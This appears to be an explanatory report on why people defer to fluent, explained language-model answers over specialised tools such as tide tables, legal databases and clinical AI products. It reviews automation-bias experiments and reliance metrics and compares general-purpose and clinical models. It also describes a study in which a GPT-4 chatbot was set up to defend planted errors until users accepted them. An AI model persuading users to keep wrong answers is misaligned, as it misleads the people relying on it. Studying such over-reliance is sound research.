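# Why users defer to fluent, explained answers from general-purpose language models over specialised tools

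## Language models, specialised tools and misplaced trust

People with a factual or technical question can now often ask either of two kinds of computer system. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answers in ordinary sentences on almost any subject and usually gives reasons. A specialised tool, such as a chess engine or a medical risk calculator, handles one kind of task and may return only a number, label, chart or list. The tool has often been more accurate, though not in every field, and less dependably so as language models improve. It therefore matters whether people follow the language model when they would do better with the tool, and whether its prose and reasons persuade them to do so. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers have each studied parts of this, usually with one system at a time.

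On 14 October 2025, according to Upworthy, two walkers got into trouble at Sully Island, off south Wales, which people can reach on foot only around low tide. One of them had asked ChatGPT when low tide would be. Grice, in *Planning a festive swim?*, reported for BBC Wales that ChatGPT gave the time as 09:30, which was wrong by two hours. The sea covered the causeway before the pair could get back, and the coastguard rescued them. Free tide tables had the right time. When the BBC asked ChatGPT the same question, it got the same wrong answer, and on another attempt one that was five hours out.

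A tide table lists times and heights for a named place and date, without explanation. Readers can check that they have the right place and day and compare the figures with a second site, but they have no practical way to check the tidal calculation itself. They can ask a chatbot for its source, for its reasoning, or for the answer again, but none of this tests the time of low tide unless it leads back to a table. Asking again could even have made things worse here, because the BBC got the same error when it repeated the question, and a walker might have taken that as confirmation. Steven Schockaert, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, suggested to Grice that models trained on running text struggle to pull the right value out of a table, which is how tide times are published. This is one expert's guess, but if he is right, the model had access to the correct time and failed to extract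 it.

### Terms

"General-purpose" describes the range of questions a model can answer, not whether it answers in conversation. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, contrast older assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which used narrow AI for tasks like turning text into speech and classifying what the user wanted, with newer ones that run on general-purpose models. Siri held conversations of a sort without being general-purpose, and a clinical reference product can answer in paragraphs while serving only one profession. An experimenter who compares a chatbot with a bare risk score therefore changes both the breadth of the system and the form of its answer, and either could explain a preference for the chatbot.

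An explanation, or rationale, means the reasons shown with an answer. It can make a good case for the answer without describing how the system arrived at it. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports a breast imaging experiment that illustrates this gap. The researchers told radiologists that a real AI system would support them, and offered some of them heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the suspicious parts of an image. The heatmaps looked like a record of a machine's reasoning, but a senior radiologist had drawn them by hand.

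Trust is a user's belief that a system will be right, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the system's answer, which they measure by watching what the user does. One can occur without the other. For example, a tired clinician may doubt a piece of software and still click "accept".

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. These definitions depend only on the outcome. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues use the same terms to describe the process, so for them over-reliance means agreeing with a suggestion after little or no reflection, whether or not it is correct. Someone who accepts a wrong answer after thinking hard about it has over-relied only in the outcome sense. This report uses the outcome definitions from here on, because an observer can apply them without guessing how hard anyone thought.

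Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance but can do as much harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model on its own scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impressions, or they may have asked poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

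Deference, finally, means following one source over another when the two disagree. A person who has seen only one answer may rely on it too much, but is not deferring to it in this sense.

### Accepting, consulting and choosing

Discussions of trust in AI tend to run together three situations that call for different evidence.

Most experiments show participants one system's answer, which they accept or reject. This measures how readily people take advice from that system, but not which system they would have chosen to consult.

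People choose what to consult before they decide whether to accept its answer. The walker at Sully Island had no conflicting answers to weigh, because by his own account he used ChatGPT to find the time of low tide, and nothing in Grice's report suggests that he also saw a tide table. Habit and convenience may explain such a choice just as well as a belief about accuracy. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues measured consulting and accepting separately by hiding the suggestion until the radiologist clicked a button. Participants clicked in 84% of tasks. They made the correct decision 65% of the time when they had looked and 61% when they had not, but this gap is weak evidence about the value of looking because they chose when to look.

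A user may trust a language model even when another source conflicts with it. In a New York court case, Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for an injured airline passenger, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it fabricated several judicial decisions. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) records that Schwartz looked up the citation for one of them, an appeal court ruling known as "Varghese", and could not find it. He submitted the case to the court anyway. He recalled thinking that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere" and that it might be unpublished or hard to access.

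The specialised source had returned nothing, which could mean either that the case did not exist or that the database did not hold it. Schwartz had some grounds for the second reading. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reported that he told the court his firm's legal database had limited access to federal cases. ChatGPT, meanwhile, had supplied a text with named judges, a docket number and citations to further decisions. Much of this could have been checked. The docket number belonged to a different case, and several of the cited decisions did not exist either. Castel called the text's legal analysis "gibberish". He also found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through conscious avoidance of the truth. Schwartz's testimony about what he believed deserves some caution, both because of that finding and because a lawyer facing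 sanctions has reasons to present himself as deceived.

### Older research on machine advice

Researchers studied misplaced trust in machines long before chatbots existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Sánchez traces the idea to human-factors research in aviation, from which it spread to the study of clinical software. The tendency may have less to do with machines than its name implies. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as the work of either an AI system or a human expert. The advice damaged their diagnoses to a similar extent under either label.

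*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) as the standard reference for algorithm aversion, where people trust computers less than would be rational, and Logg and colleagues (2019) for algorithm appreciation, where people trust them too much. Each occurs in some circumstances, so neither describes how people treat machines in general.

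The larger difficulty here is that this early work compared a machine adviser with a human one. Preferring an algorithm's forecast to a colleague's doesn't show which of two algorithms someone would prefer, which is the choice a person faces with a chatbot in one window and a risk calculator in another. The research also has little bearing on an adviser that can argue, because the advice it studied was narrow in form. Many experiments on advice follow the judge-advisor design, in which a participant answers a question, receives an adviser's answer and then gives a final one. Jones and colleagues point out that the advice in such studies has usually been a numerical estimate or a choice between two options, and that the advisers have almost always been human.

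### Over-reliance on a bare suggestion

A computer can mislead people without fluent prose. In the best-known demonstration, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what was presented as an AI system. For each image, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, a grade on the standard scale for classifying breast images. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

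| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers each graded roughly two or three of the 12 misleading cases correctly, compared with five or six for very experienced readers. The inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, making the image look more worrying than it was.

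The suggestions came with no argument in words, but they did include a heatmap that readers could turn off. Screenshots of it appear in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal.

Nobody in the experiment graded the mammograms without AI suggestions, so the drop of about 60 points among inexperienced readers reflects both the help they got from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but it does not estimate how often they make such errors in a working clinic.

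*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that does include the missing baseline, because its nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI annotations. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the AI and 23.3% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune. It also fits poorly with the mammography study, in which very experienced radiologists did badly on misleading cases.

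An AI tool can mislead users even when it marks nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) dropped from 71% when they worked alone to 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its test set was deliberately rich in errors.

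Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues came closest to testing whether reasons change how much people defer to AI suggestions. Their 92 radiologists decided correctly 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. One group saw only the suggestion, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open the heatmap and a chart of the case attributes that had supposedly driven the suggestion. The groups' error rates did not differ significantly. But participants opened the chart for longer than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where they could, so the third group's result mostly concerns reasons that people ignored. By contrast, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which heatmaps cut automation bias among junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0%.

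None of these explanations were written in sentences. The most direct evidence on explanations that are comes from Jones and colleagues, whose participants answered hard two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and then received advice on five of them. In one experiment, some participants saw a single line naming an answer, while others had a text conversation of up to five minutes with a language model instructed to argue for it. The conversation was substantially more persuasive. Across the four experiments, advisers were more convincing when arguing for the right answer only if participants had been confident to begin with. Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to argue for a fixed answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to everyday use. In medicine, Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse.

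Sánchez offers the plausible hypothesis that misplaced trust may depend partly on how much work it takes to check an answer. A radiologist can check a flagged region by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis that arrives as a paragraph of reasoning takes about as much work as reaching one unaided. Yet a paragraph also gives the reader more information for spotting a mistake than a bare category does. Jones and colleagues suggest that conversation might either expose an adviser's incompetence or cover it with rhetoric. If a bare category is already enough to mislead most radiologists, the open question is how much more persuasive reasons and fluent wording make an answer, and whether they do this for right answers as well as wrong ones.

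## How misplaced trust is measured

Someone who agrees with a chatbot may have trusted it or may already have had the same answer in mind. Researchers therefore need to know what people would have answered on their own to tell whether explanations make people accept correct answers in particular or just more answers overall.

### Answering twice

Researchers usually measure misplaced trust with the judge-advisor design, using a computer as the adviser. Participants answer once before they see the advice and once after. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them worked this way.

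The design yields some simple measures. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the advice, and the switching rate is the share of first answers that participants change after seeing it. When the answers are numbers, researchers can also calculate how far someone moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A person who first estimates 100, hears advice of 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3, because they moved 30% of the way towards it. The weight cannot be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate, because there is no distance between them.

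None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. A participant who switches often may be gullible, or may be bad at the task and sensible enough to take help. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore split the results by who was right to begin with. They set aside cases where the first answer and the advice agreed, since nobody can tell from those whom the participant relied on. That leaves four outcomes:

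| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Took right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

This is a narrower notion of over-reliance than the one used elsewhere in this report, because it leaves out people who held the same wrong answer before the system gave it to them. Two ratios summarise the table:

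relative AI reliance = times the user took right advice after starting wrong ÷ times the user started wrong and got right advice

relative self-reliance = times the user resisted wrong advice after starting right ÷ times the user started right and got wrong advice

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. On two-option questions, someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will score about 0.3 on the first ratio and 0.7 on the second. The second score is high only because this person rarely switches. For such questions, the sum of the ratios is therefore more informative than either alone, and a sum of 1 means that the user can't tell right advice from wrong.

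Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier that was right on half of the reviews shown. Participants who saw only the advice switched to it 29.6% of the time when it was right (AI reliance) and kept their own answer 71.9% of the time when it was wrong (self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice. This is little evidence that they could recognise wrong advice, although the paper interprets the 71.9% that way. Participants who also saw highlighted words as an explanation had an AI reliance of 38.9% and a self-reliance of 69.5%, so they switched to right advice more often than to wrong advice (30.5%). This is some sign that they could tell the two apart, but the increase in AI reliance was only just significant and the decrease in self-reliance was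 not significant.

### When users have no first answer

Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's may change the behaviour being studied. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may anchor on their first answer after committing to it, and that in many real decisions they don't give one. The walker at Sully Island presumably had no firm estimate of low tide before asking ChatGPT. Two-stage experiments may therefore underestimate how readily people accept an answer to a question they could not have answered themselves.

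Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, designed a one-stage test for this situation. They gave high school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, each with a language model's answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. The main measure was:

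false trust = wrong answers judged right ÷ all answers judged right

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it measures the risk a user runs when accepting an answer. It can mislead as a measure of persuasion, because the denominator grows as people accept more answers. Participants who saw no explanation judged 57.3% of answers to be right, and their false trust was 47.3%. Participants who saw an argument for the answer judged 66.0% to be right, and their false trust was 43.9%. The second group had lower false trust but accepted more wrong answers, about 29 per 100 shown, compared with 27 in the first group.

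### Confidence and the two gaps

Whether people accept or reject an answer doesn't show how much they trust it. Someone who is 55% sure of an answer and someone who is 99% sure may both accept it, but only the first is likely to check it. Researchers can instead ask participants how likely they think an answer is to be right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Participants saw a question and the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen option, which chatbots don't normally display. In an illustration from the paper, the model's probability is 0.46 and the reader's estimate is 0.95.

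The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well the user's confidence does. To calculate the match, one can sort the answers into groups by confidence, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

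calibration gap = users' calibration error − model's calibration error

The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A standard score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

discrimination gap = model's discrimination score − users' discrimination score

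Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, or vice versa. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 questions. A user who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right has no calibration error, but a discrimination score of 0.5, so they can't tell which answers to check. Another user who gives every right answer 95% and every wrong answer 90% discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.39.

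Both gaps are measured against the model's own confidence, so a small gap is reassuring only if that confidence is accurate. The gaps are still useful for comparing chatbots with specialised tools, because they show how much information about confidence is lost between the model and the reader. A risk calculator that prints "46%" gives its confidence as a number, whereas a chatbot's reader has to infer it from the prose, and Steyvers and colleagues found that readers tended to overestimate it.

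### Deference between two systems

All of the measures so far involve one system. Deference needs two that disagree. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. The same idea works if both recommendations come from machines:

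deference to the model = disagreements in which the user follows the model ÷ all disagreements

An invented example shows how deferring to a language model can make a user less accurate. The user asks a specialised tool and a language model the same 100 two-option questions. Both are right on 75, only the tool is right on 15, only the model is right on 5, and neither is right on 5. The tool scores 90 and the model 80. They disagree on only 20 questions, because with two options they give the same answer whenever both are right or both are wrong.

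| How the user chooses | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 90 |
| Always follows the model | 80 |
| Follows the model in 70% of disagreements, whichever is right | 83 |
| Follows whichever system is right | 95 |

The user in the third row gets 83 answers right: the 75 that both the model and the tool get right, 70% of the 5 that only the model gets right (3.5), and 30% of the 15 that only the tool gets right (4.5). This user's preference for the model results in 7 fewer right answers than always following the tool.

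An agreement rate would barely show that preference. The user's final answers match the model's on 94 questions and the tool's on 86, and these counts are close because the two systems give the same answer on 80. A researcher studying deference has to look at the questions where the two systems disagree, and there may be few of these when both systems are good.

The explanation for the user's mistakes depends on what the user could have known. Guo and colleagues separate the loss caused by following a source too often or too rarely from the loss caused by poor discrimination, which means following it on the wrong occasions. If the questions contain clues to which system is right, so that the user could score 95, then following the model in 14 of the 20 disagreements, but choosing those 14 as well as possible, would give a score of 86. The user who scores 83 therefore loses 9 answers by following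 the model too often and 3 by choosing the occasions badly. If there are no such clues, the best policy is to follow the tool every time, for a score of 90, and the whole loss of 7 comes from following the model too often. Advice to "think critically about each answer" might help in the first case but would be useless in the second, where the user would do better to learn which system has the better record.

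Guo and colleagues also object to the common practice of calling every accepted error over-reliance. If an AI is right 90% of the time and its user has nothing else to go on, accepting its answers is the right policy even though one in ten will be wrong. This is a fair criticism of the outcome definition, which is still useful for counting harms but doesn't show that a user behaved unreasonably.

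### When persuasion helps

An explanation that makes every answer more persuasive can raise or lower a user's accuracy, depending on how good the model is. In Schoeffer and colleagues' framework for two-option decisions, a final decision is right if the user accepts right advice or overrides wrong advice. If the model is right on a share *p* of questions, then:

user accuracy = *p* × (acceptance of right answers) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − acceptance of wrong answers)

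In a second invented example, an explanation raises acceptance of right answers from 70% to 85% and acceptance of wrong ones from 50% to 70%.

| Model accuracy | User accuracy without explanation | User accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 74% |
| 50% | 60% | 57.5% |

The explanation adds *p* × 15 percentage points through right answers and takes away (1 − *p*) × 20 points through wrong ones. Setting the two equal gives the model accuracy at which the explanation makes no difference:

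break-even accuracy = rise for wrong answers ÷ (rise for right answers + rise for wrong answers) = 20 ÷ 35 ≈ 57%

The explanation raises the user's accuracy when the model is right more than 57% of the time and lowers it when the model is right less often. But at every level of model accuracy, it makes the user worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without the explanation, the user accepts right answers 20 points more often than wrong ones, and with it the gap falls to 15 points. The user still scores higher with the better model because accepting more answers raises accuracy when most of them are right. An experiment that measured only accuracy would count this as a success for explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) avoids that mistake. It reports that natural-language explanations raised its measure of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points but did not measurably help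 people tell right advice from wrong.

The break-even point compares having an explanation with not having one, so it doesn't show that the user is doing well. At 74%, the user in the example still does worse than someone who accepts every answer from the 80% model, and much worse than someone who follows a tool that is right 90% of the time.

The formula also assumes two options, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. With more options, they may replace one wrong answer with another. If people who reject a wrong answer find the right one only half the time, accepting a wrong answer reduces their accuracy by less, and the break-even accuracy in the example falls to 40%.

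This matters when interpreting the research because experimenters often show participants far more wrong answers than users would normally see. Schemmer and colleagues and Palod and colleagues both set the system's accuracy at 50% because they wanted to study errors. In such an experiment, the explanation in the example would look harmful, although it would raise accuracy for users of a model that is right 80% of the time. Readers can put a more realistic accuracy into the formula, but they should treat the result with caution because the acceptance rates would probably change too. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people adjust to the quality of advice, relying too much on very accurate systems and too little on poor ones.

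### Trust ratings and behaviour

Questionnaires take less work than these methods, and most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included some kind of self-report. Trust ratings do give some information about behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust scale were more likely to follow the AI's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed the advice. In the hotel-review experiment, the explained advice persuaded more people whose first answer was wrong, but average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

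*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

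People rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy than the human ones (5.64 to 4.35 out of 7) and their advice as more convincing (5.01 to 3.45). Yet they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were not statistically significant. Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human. The researchers repeated the main analyses with just these people and again found higher ratings for AI and no significant difference in donations.

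One likely reason is that the two kinds of adviser recommended much the same thing. When they named a sum, it averaged £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans, so extra trust in the AI could have done little to change donations. The experiment might also have missed an effect of a few pounds, since the margin of error on each average was about £4. Because there is no correct donation, the results can't show whether anyone trusted the AI too much. They do show that a large difference in rated trust needn't come with a difference in behaviour, so a survey finding that people "trust" chatbots shouldn't be treated as evidence that they follow them.

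Sometimes researchers can measure reliance only with a questionnaire. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts for factory managers. The dashboard made no recommendations for managers to accept or reject, so the researchers could not compare acceptance rates. Instead, they asked managers how willing they would be to rely on each system for later decisions, and called this "intended reliance" to distinguish it from actual reliance. The same problem arises whenever a specialised tool supplies evidence rather than an answer.

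### Detecting over-reliance from mouse and keyboard

Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so the measures above can't be used to warn a user during a task. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in the way people type, scroll and click. Seventy-seven participants from two universities worked with a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had primed with plausible errors and told to defend those errors. The participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the article and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the ranking, it was how much worse the participant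 did with the chatbot than without it.

A browser extension logged every action. The researchers cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar sequences. They kept only the groups whose link with over-reliance also appeared in data they had set aside. Participants who over-relied heavily tended to paste five or six times a minute with little editing, and to make large jumps between blocks of text. In the ranking task, they went back to the chatbot for each item. Those who relied on it less began by reading the task and edited what they pasted.

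The fifth, less obvious pattern appeared in the ranking task. Nine participants paused for a long time and then typed and retyped questions to the chatbot, apparently because they doubted its answer. They were questioning the same chatbot that had made the error, and they still ended up over-relying on it. One wrote of discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me".

These patterns are still far from a working detector of over-reliance. Some of the link with copying is nearly automatic, since anyone who pastes a paragraph with planted errors keeps them unless they edit the text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that haste, low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject could produce the same behaviour, and each task had a 15-minute limit. They also say they collected too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

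## When the specialised tool is the more accurate one

Following a language model over a specialised tool makes a user less accurate only if the tool is right more often when the two disagree. Whether it is depends on the kind of tool. Some are language models that a company has adapted to one field by training them further or connecting them to a library of trusted sources. Others are programs that compute or search, such as a chess engine or a database of court judgments. A third kind is the predictor, a model trained on one kind of data, such as scans or blood results, that returns a label or a probability. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care*, a review, makes a similar division within medicine because the systems differ in their evidence base and their risks. There is less reason to expect an advantage over ChatGPT from a clinical product built on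 a language model than from a chess engine, because the clinical product has much in common with ChatGPT.

### Clinical products and general-purpose models

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are language-model products for health professionals. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes both as drawing only on clinical sources. In June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing the two products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general-purpose models did better on all three of the study's tests.

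The first test was 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, where each question has a known right answer. The second was 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores written answers against criteria from physicians. For the third, the researchers took 100 questions that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's own GPT system during routine care. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them, with three physicians assigned to each answer. They gave scores from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise online, gives the results:

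| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The clinical products therefore did about as well with physicians as the free summary at the top of a Google search. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* adds that the general-purpose models did better on most individual clinical queries, as well as on average.

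The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) dates the general-purpose models' answers to February 2026. For the clinical products, it lists September 2025 and February 2026 for OpenEvidence, and November 2025 and February 2026 for UpToDate Expert AI. Some of the clinical products' answers may therefore have come from versions three to five months older than the general-purpose models they were compared with.

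The size of the lead also varies greatly between tests. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. On HealthBench, the lowest-scoring general-purpose model was 14.4 points ahead of the better clinical product. Strong systems have little room to differ on exam questions, which may explain some of this, but MedQA is also the only one of the three tests where good writing doesn't raise the score.

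### The vendors' objections

OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". The company says the researchers had asked to use its software to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's policies and stood by the results. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski declines to judge the claims that rest on private dealings, which no outsider can judge. A competing interest could have influenced which tests the team chose, though it would have had less effect on physicians who didn't know whose answers they were reading.

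The contamination objection is easier to assess. MedQA and HealthBench are both public, so a model may have seen the questions and answers during training. The journal's reviewers had already raised this. They also objected that the first version of the paper tested an OpenAI model on an OpenAI benchmark, with an OpenAI model as the only grader. In response, the researchers added the 100 clinical queries, which had never been public, and replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These are the three models under test, so each graded its own answers as well as the others'. The researchers accepted that this could bias the results and told the reviewers that they regard the physicians' ratings as the primary evidence.

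Kucharski recalls that in 2025 OpenEvidence announced the first perfect score by an AI on the licensing exam that MedQA is modelled on, so the company cannot easily dismiss exam questions altogether.

UpToDate complained instead that the sample of clinical queries was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The researchers had published their rating guide and some sample questions, but not the whole set. Keeping the questions private protects them from contamination but also stops other researchers from checking the result.

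### Do the ratings reward good prose?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that holistic ratings favour general-purpose models because these models are more fluent and conversational. If physicians give higher marks to well-written answers, their ratings can't independently show whether users are wrong to prefer a language model, since users may be swayed by good writing too.

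The problem affects HealthBench, which scores communication along with content. Kucharski quotes an example from OpenEvidence in which the product lost 20% for leaving out a particular email header. MedQA isn't affected, because software extracted each system's final answer and compared it with a key.

Of the three, the physicians' ratings are the most likely to be influenced by how an answer is written. Without a reference answer, a physician has to judge correctness by reading the system's answer, much as a user would. Clarity was also one of the four scores, and OpenEvidence came last on it with a mean of 2.84. The researchers concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge", and told the reviewers that its correctness was comparable. If so, much of OpenEvidence's deficit comes from how it writes, and the 3.24 in the table understates how often it is right.

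The physicians' written notes on low-scoring answers complicate this reading. The researchers sorted the notes into types of error:

| System | Factual error | Incomplete content | Safety-critical omission | Hard to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenEvidence | 4 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

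Factual errors were rare for every system here. OpenEvidence stood out for disorganised answers, as expected, but also for omitting safety information, which is a fault of content. A physician may have overlooked a warning in a badly organised answer, and a product meant for quick reference may leave out more on purpose. Notes were optional, so the counts are only a rough guide. The physicians' direct ratings of whether an answer was harmful or contained invented information did not differ significantly between systems.

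It is also odd that all 12 raters ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical products overall, yet agreed only slightly better than chance on individual answers. Their reliability score was between 0.10 and 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement. This pattern could arise if each physician consistently liked the general-purpose models' style, or if those models really were a little better and individual scores were noisy.

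One reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The researchers declined, arguing that presentation is part of each product and affects clinicians in practice. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing a product, because clear writing saves time and prevents misreading, but it leaves open whether the models' medical content was better. Ghassemi considered the clinical queries among the most compelling parts of the study, so her remark is a reason to interpret the ratings carefully, not to ignore them.

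### A later preprint with the opposite result

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng et al., 2026), a preprint from the same month, favoured OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 physicians compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The questions were 620 queries that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence and 187 from HealthBench. Each physician judged answers to questions from their own specialty, without knowing which system had written them. They rated OpenEvidence highest on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, according to *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models* by iatroX, which runs a rival clinical product.

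None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, but Spichak reports, citing the disclosure statement, that the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians for their ratings. The main set of questions also came from OpenEvidence's users.

iatroX observes that the NYU questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT system, and the preprint's came from physicians who had chosen OpenEvidence. People tend to take a question to the system they expect to handle it well. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre and uses both kinds of system, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. If other physicians do the same, the NYU questions suited the general-purpose models and the preprint's suited OpenEvidence.

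The two studies also asked physicians to judge different things. The NYU team scored clarity, where OpenEvidence is weak, while Feng and colleagues scored source quality and verifiability, where a product that cites the literature has an obvious advantage. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 of its references and confirmed none as fabricated, although they did not test whether the references supported the claims. A rater who takes citations as a sign of accuracy is making a similar mistake to one who is won over by fluent prose, so Ghassemi's concern also applies to the study by Feng and colleagues.

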